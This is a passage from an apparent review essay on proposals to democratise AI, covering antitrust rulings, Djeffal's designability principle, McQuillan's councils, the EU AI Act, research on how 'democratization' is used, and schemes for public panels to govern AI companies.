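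American courts have since ruled on several of his examples. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A year later he banned exclusive distribution deals, including those for Google's AI app Gemini, and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals. He declined to make it sell its browser, Chrome, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. In April 2025 another judge, Leonie Brinkema, found illegal monopolies in Google's advertising technology, although she did not find the DoubleClick purchase itself anticompetitive. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg rejected the government's attempt to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta. The government had to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the ruling, and by then Meta was competing with TikTok and YouTube. The search and Meta cases went to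 appeal in early 2026.

The search ruling is closer to the Hamiltonian position, since it leaves Google intact under new rules. The Meta ruling supports Pasquale's advice to stop a bad merger before it happens. The government sued in 2020, eight years after Facebook bought Instagram, and the market had changed in the meantime.

### Democratic decisions about design

Even a market of small companies could produce AI that nobody had voted for. Christian Djeffal, a legal scholar, uses human rights law to work out when a democracy has to decide about AI. The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to restrict certain rights only "in accordance with the law", and Djeffal treats law as a stand-in for a democratic decision made in advance. If an AI system affects human rights, its use needs such a decision, with safeguards against abuse. This holds however independently the system acts,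 because a program that only makes recommendations can affect people's rights as much as one that decides. The argument works best against public authorities, because parliament would usually have to pass a law before it applied to a private company.

Djeffal thinks that handing decisions to machines can be compatible with democracy. He cites a 2009 ruling on the Lisbon Treaty, in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed powers to move from the member states to the European Union only if Germany's legislature kept an effective influence on European politics. Djeffal calls this "rebalancing" and would apply it to AI. If a welfare agency lets a program sort the unemployed, as Norway's planned to, the question is what new form of democratic influence makes up for the power that people have given away.

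People can influence choices about AI on three layers: technical, social and governance. Djeffal's example of a technical choice is a program that assigns children to schools. Suppose a girl lives 400 meters from one school, across a busy road, and 900 meters from another, along quiet streets. A program that picks the shortest route sends her to the first school, and one that picks the safest route sends her to the second. A third program, designed to give each school a good social mix, might send her to either, depending on her family's background and who else is enrolled. All three could work perfectly, but each carries out a different school policy. Djeffal warns that computer scientists, who are trained to pursue goals such as efficiency, often don't notice that they are choosing a policy.

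The social layer concerns what people do with the output. For example, credit scores were meant to predict whether people repay their debts, but some employers have decided, independently of the code, to use them to judge whether job applicants are reliable. On the governance layer, societies decide which institutions oversee AI and whether to treat it as an ethical or a political matter. Djeffal notes that people usually discuss stem cells as an ethical matter and mobile networks as a political one, though each raises both ethical and political questions.

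Djeffal proposes a principle for developers called designability. A system should be changeable, so that a new majority can alter it, and intelligible to the people it affects. They should understand the choices behind it and know whether and how it can be changed, which takes more than an explanation of a single result. Djeffal understates how hard it is to make a system changeable when he writes that machine learning is changeable "by definition" because it adapts. A program that adapts to new data keeps the goal its owner gave it, and the parents in the school example need a way to change that goal.

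In 2019 Djeffal found no general duty to design AI for democracy. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to creating one. It names democracy among the values it protects and classes systems meant to influence elections or voting as high-risk. Programs that assign pupils to schools are also high-risk. Their developers must document them and make human oversight possible, and a public authority must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using one. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

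But the Act does not require anyone to ask the parents which goal they prefer. It mainly protects democracy from harm by AI, and does little to make AI design democratic. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for this group.

### Councils instead of codes

Dan McQuillan would not let the authorities set the goal. He objects to codes of AI ethics because they treat bias as a fault in an otherwise fair society. He borrows the philosopher Henri Bergson's term "ready-made problems" for tasks that come with their assumptions built in. In Britain, for example, senior figures suggested that AI might save the underfunded health service. A network can then learn to ration care more efficiently, but that doesn't address why the service has so little money.

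He wants people's councils and assemblies where those who will be affected by a system help to decide what the problem is, whom a solution might hurt and what limits to set. He also wants workers to organize this way, both in AI companies and in the jobs that AI will change. His model is the Lucas Plan of the 1970s, in which employees of a British arms manufacturer designed socially useful products that their factories could make instead. The plan shows that workers can contribute a great deal, but the company rejected it, and such plans achieve little when owners are free to refuse them.

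McQuillan's other example was more successful for a time. After protests by its employees, Google decided in 2018 not to renew a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, but in 2025 it dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons. Protest can change a company's decision, but the company can later reverse it if the protesters have no lasting right to take part in such decisions.

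In his chapter, McQuillan calls it "laughable" that neural networks might soon do any mental task that takes a person less than a second, but today's models do many that take people hours. His political argument still holds, because it matters more who chose a system's goal as the system gets better at reaching it.

### Where the remedies conflict

Pasquale admits that those who would break up large companies and those who would regulate them as utilities probably cannot agree in the long run. Splitting a company into ten gives its customers alternatives, but a regulator then has ten companies to watch, and the data may be in ten places. A company regulated as a utility keeps its size and perhaps its influence over the regulator. Neither approach would satisfy McQuillan, since ten competing companies can all pursue profit in the same way, and a state that is cutting welfare may do little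 to protect the people who depend on it.

Djeffal and McQuillan disagree more fundamentally. A parliament could pass a clear law allowing a program to find disabled people whose benefits can be cut, with safeguards and a right to human review. This law would meet Djeffal's demand for a democratic decision, though a court might still find the cuts disproportionate. McQuillan would still see the program as the kind of AI he opposes, even if a majority supported it. Djeffal's approach gives people who lose an election little protection beyond their rights. McQuillan doesn't explain why a council should be able to overrule a parliament, or who would choose the council's members.

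Djeffal's list of democratic methods includes panels of randomly selected citizens, and a law could give such a panel the final say on, for example, how a city assigns its school places. This is easiest where a public authority buys or builds the system, because it can make the panel's decision a condition of the contract. For a panel to change a private product such as Google Photos, a law would first have to oblige Google to follow the panel's decisions.

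## How the book was received and how the debate went on

Few people reviewed the book. The publisher's blurb mentions one scholarly review, by Alexander Godulla in the German journal *Communicatio Socialis* in 2020, and coverage on a Russian book site in May 2021.

Godulla, who teaches empirical communication research in Leipzig, thinks AI needs a broad public debate based on facts, and that films about murderous computers make such a debate harder. He praises the book's unusual range of perspectives and recommends it to researchers who want to identify problems or find research questions. He is also glad that the texts are in English, since AI is a global subject.

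Godulla warns readers who want hard data that they will probably be disappointed, because the authors mostly interpret rather than measure. This is fair to most of the book, but a little unfair to the interviews in Norway and Montréal and to Burkhardt's count of GitHub projects. Godulla also observes that the authors assume a critique of power and ideology is needed. He says this mildly, but it is the more serious point, because authors who start from this assumption may not look closely at cases where access has helped people. Sudmann's brief treatment of the plant-disease app is an example.

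Godulla finds the language rather complex and says the book assumes a lot of prior knowledge. He concludes that it is probably unsuitable for bachelor's students, but interesting for teachers and researchers who want new ideas. The publisher quotes only the second half of this sentence, replacing the word "aber" ("but") with an ellipsis and omitting his reservation about bachelor's students.

The review is less than two pages long and names none of the contributors. Godulla doesn't discuss Sudmann's claim that access is not enough without control. Others took up that issue, often without citing the book.

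### Four meanings of one word

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things people mean by the phrase: that more people should use AI, help develop it, share in its profits, or help govern it, which means deciding how anyone may use, develop and share it. None of the paper's 72 references is to Sudmann's book, so Seger and her colleagues seem to have arrived at his distinction independently.

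Unlike Sudmann, they also give a reason why control should come first. Suppose an AI tool can discover new medicines but also, with little effort, poisons for chemical weapons. Only a few researchers would gain much from using it. If the public could decide, it might license the tool to a few laboratories and make the medicines available to everyone. Releasing the tool to all would then go against what people wanted. On this view, wider access is democratic only when people would choose it through a democratic procedure. They suggest that anyone who just means "make available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility" instead of "democratization".

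This answers Bostrom's worry about the dangerous button better than Sudmann does, but it assumes that a restriction will work. Seger and colleagues mention that Meta gave only approved researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA in early 2023, and that the weights leaked a week later. Citizens who want to restrict a model therefore have to decide before its owner loses control of it.

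Sudmann's book contains little about profits, apart from Dippel's demand that AI belong to the people. Seger and colleagues discuss the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company would promise to donate part of its profits in any year when they exceeded, for example, 1 percent of the world's economic output. A company could keep this promise and still make every decision about its technology alone.

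### How researchers use the word

Sudmann and Burkhardt had mainly examined what companies meant by democratization. In *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues studied scientific papers on machine learning and on natural language processing, the field that builds programs for human language. They searched for the letters "democra" in papers up to November 2023 from the main archive of language-processing research and three leading machine learning conferences. Removing irrelevant matches, such as the names of political organizations, left 916 passages from 506 papers.

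Democratization was by far the most common theme, with 213 papers. Another 67 discussed what democracy needs or benefits from, 58 discussed dangers to it, and 35 used it as a mathematical idea, for example by giving several programs one vote each. The papers on democratization mostly linked it with access, ease of use and lower costs, whereas the others more often mentioned debate and collective decisions. Of the papers on democratization, 59 percent did not say what would bring it about, and 75 percent did not say what it was for. One paper stated "an ambitious goal of democratizing the cost of pretraining", which seems to mean making it cheaper.

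Only one team member coded these causes and goals, working from short passages, so the two percentages are rough. But the researchers also read 30 of the papers in full, and none discussed exactly what it was democratizing or included a plan for doing so. The findings about values are less certain. On the concepts in each passage, including values, the two annotators reached an agreement score of only 0.349, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers call this moderate to high because two people choosing from 110 concepts are unlikely to agree by chance, but the score they used, Cohen's kappa, already corrects for chance.

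The paper by Subramonian and colleagues is also the clearest case of the book influencing AI research itself. They cite Sudmann's introduction, Burkhardt's chapter and the interview with Waibel for the claim that democratizing AI mostly means access, and present their own results as systematic evidence for it. They also cite Inga Luchs, a media scholar whose work draws on the book, and single out Djeffal for connecting democratization with parliaments and democratic traditions.

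Their results complicate Sudmann's explanation, which stressed what companies gain by talking about democracy when they mean access. Many authors at these conferences work for companies, but many others have no product to sell and use the word in the same way. Some of them probably just picked up a pleasant word for "cheaper and easier", and most of the papers that mention democracy do so only once.

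Subramonian and colleagues ask researchers either to draw on theories of democracy or to write "access" instead of "democratization". *Democratizing AI*, a New Global Politics essay on the same confusion, argues that access only partly realizes democratic ideals, because democracy is at heart a fair, free and equal way of making decisions together.

### Can the public control a large model?

In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) calls the democratization of large language models "illusory". Rehak, who works at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, cites none of the book's texts in his passage on the subject, but he makes the same distinction between access, which companies lease to their users, and control, which they keep. As evidence, he quotes the email in which Sutskever said that OpenAI would become less open.

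Rehak is pessimistic because large models take so many resources to build. Developers have to collect data from all over the world, sort it, train the model and pay people to correct its answers, with much of this work done in poorer countries. They have to repeat the work as data and systems age. Only rich organizations can afford this, so Rehak compares large models to nuclear power, which powerful institutions have to run centrally. He thinks democratization might still be possible for small, specialized systems.

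One partial counterexample is BLOOM, a language model for 46 languages that, according to Seger and colleagues, more than 1,000 volunteers developed over a year. The start-up Hugging Face coordinated the project, and the French government funded it. So a large group outside the biggest companies can build such a model, but it needs public money to do so and continued funding to keep the model up to date.

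The comparison with nuclear power also weakens Rehak's argument. Germany's parliament decided in 2011 to close the country's reactors, and the last three shut down in 2023. Parliament didn't need to be able to build a reactor to do this. The difficulty of building large models likewise doesn't determine who can govern them, though Rehak treats it as if it did.

One of Rehak's own examples shows this: the software police departments have used to predict where crimes will happen. If it also counted the value of the damage, he points out, it would mainly send officers to business and financial districts. Someone has to decide whether to count that value, and a city council could do so without owning a data center.

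Others want the public to own more of the technology. Verdegem (2022), in *Dismantling AI capitalism*, proposes treating AI as a commons, a resource that people own and govern together. He does not cite Sudmann's book, but he describes a possible institution, the data trust, where Sudmann had called for democratic data standards without naming one. In a data trust, people hand control over their data to a third party, which may let companies or researchers use it only for purposes agreed in advance. Verdegem also wants public computing centers and enough money for universities to keep their AI researchers. Unlike Pasquale's Jeffersonians, he doubts that breaking up the largest companies would help, because a social network's usefulness depends on everyone being on it.

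The idea of democratizing AI still has supporters. Vasilis Kostakis and Aristotle Tympas want AI to be open source, publicly funded, democratically controlled and socially owned, according to the Berkman Klein Center's summary of their proposal, *AI as commons* (2025). The full text points to the GovAI Coalition, in which hundreds of American government bodies set common standards for the AI they buy. Kostakis and Tympas would give workers, civil society and affected communities an equal say in such groups. That change seems more achievable than social ownership because the groups already exist.

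Stalder (2026) argues in *The Decline of the Digital Commons* that digital capitalism had already absorbed much of the idea of the commons in the 2010s, and that the commercial spread of AI now threatens many of the everyday sharing practices that survived.

### The case against democratizing AI

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to use. His argument doesn't depend on Sudmann's book, but it challenges several of its proposals.

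He makes five objections. The demand rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer a real need for legitimacy. It is redundant, because it overlaps with institutions that already govern AI. Participation takes a lot of time and money, which creates injustices of its own. The public can overlook moral problems. Finally, participation is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to call for it.

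Himmelreich's last objection is a good one. If a program wrongly decides that an unemployed woman needs no help, a quick appeal would help her more than a seat in an assembly. His objection about cost is also convincing, at least against holding an assembly for every update of every model. Both objections apply most to McQuillan, who puts his hopes in councils. They apply less to Djeffal, who relies largely on laws and parliaments, and Himmelreich himself concludes that democracies should improve how their administrations and executives make decisions. His argument is narrower than his title suggests, since he opposes only one way of democratizing AI.

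The redundancy objection is weaker because it applies only where public institutions already make the decisions, as in a welfare agency. No public body decided that Google Photos should stop finding gorillas, or that OpenAI should withhold the details of GPT-4. Existing institutions could take on such decisions, but someone would first have to give them the power, and giving them that power is much of what Sudmann means by control.

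Himmelreich also has readers who want more democracy. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites him to support the complaint that public consultations on AI are "superficial at best" and can make a process look fair without changing anything.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues answer the skeptics more directly. They identify eight arguments against democratization that seem plausible but that they think rest on misconceptions, and explain how to resist each one. They accept that democratization may have drawbacks, so they are not defending every proposal called democratization.

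Zimmermann's own idea of democratization starts from questions that debates about safety or national competitiveness tend to leave out. In a text for Publix, a Berlin center for journalism, Zimmermann lists three: who funds the research, who owns the data and who decides what counts as progress. Roberge, Morin and Senneville had put similar questions to Montréal's AI industry. Citizens can have a view on these questions without understanding neural networks, which weakens the case for leaving such decisions to engineers.

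### Who has the last word

Some companies have begun to consult the public. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure how much power these companies give away. Like the earlier paper Ovadya worked on with Seger, it treats democratization as a matter of governance rather than access.

The scale runs from 0 to 5 and is explained with rules on how far an AI system may go in persuading people. At level 0 the company writes the rules itself. At level 1 it asks a public panel for advice and interprets the answer as it likes. At level 2 the panel writes the rules, and the company applies them unless it uses a veto procedure fixed in advance. At level 3 the company cannot veto rules that are feasible and within the panel's task. At level 4 it must also call a panel whenever a condition set in advance is met. At level 5 democratic institutions decide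 when and how to hold such panels.

If a panel's members are badly informed or unrepresentative, a binding vote commits the company to a poor decision, so Ovadya and colleagues warn against giving panels more power too early. They prefer panels drawn by lot to open consultations because, as Seger and colleagues had argued, people who volunteer for a consultation have only a weak claim to speak for everyone else.

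Ovadya and colleagues also tell companies that democratic procedures would cost them much less than new regulation or a forced breakup. This argument may persuade a board, but it should make everyone else suspicious, because a company could hold a cheap panel to avoid an expensive law. *Beyond the Facade*, a Tech Policy Press opinion piece on participation in AI governance, similarly accuses companies of paying for advisory councils while keeping the right to ignore them, and of dissolving ethics panels when the scrutiny becomes inconvenient.

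Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment was more serious than that, but it was still near the bottom of the scale. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI system. Anthropic lightly edited the results, trained a research model on them, and later used one of the principles to train a model it released. The public had some influence, but Anthropic decided what to ask and how much of the public's input to use.

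A company could go further without giving up control permanently. Ovadya and colleagues suggest, for example, that a panel's decision could be binding for two years, or until a model reaches a certain score on a test. For this to mean much, the company would have to bind itself legally or technically, because it could abandon a public promise, as Google did with its promise on weapons.
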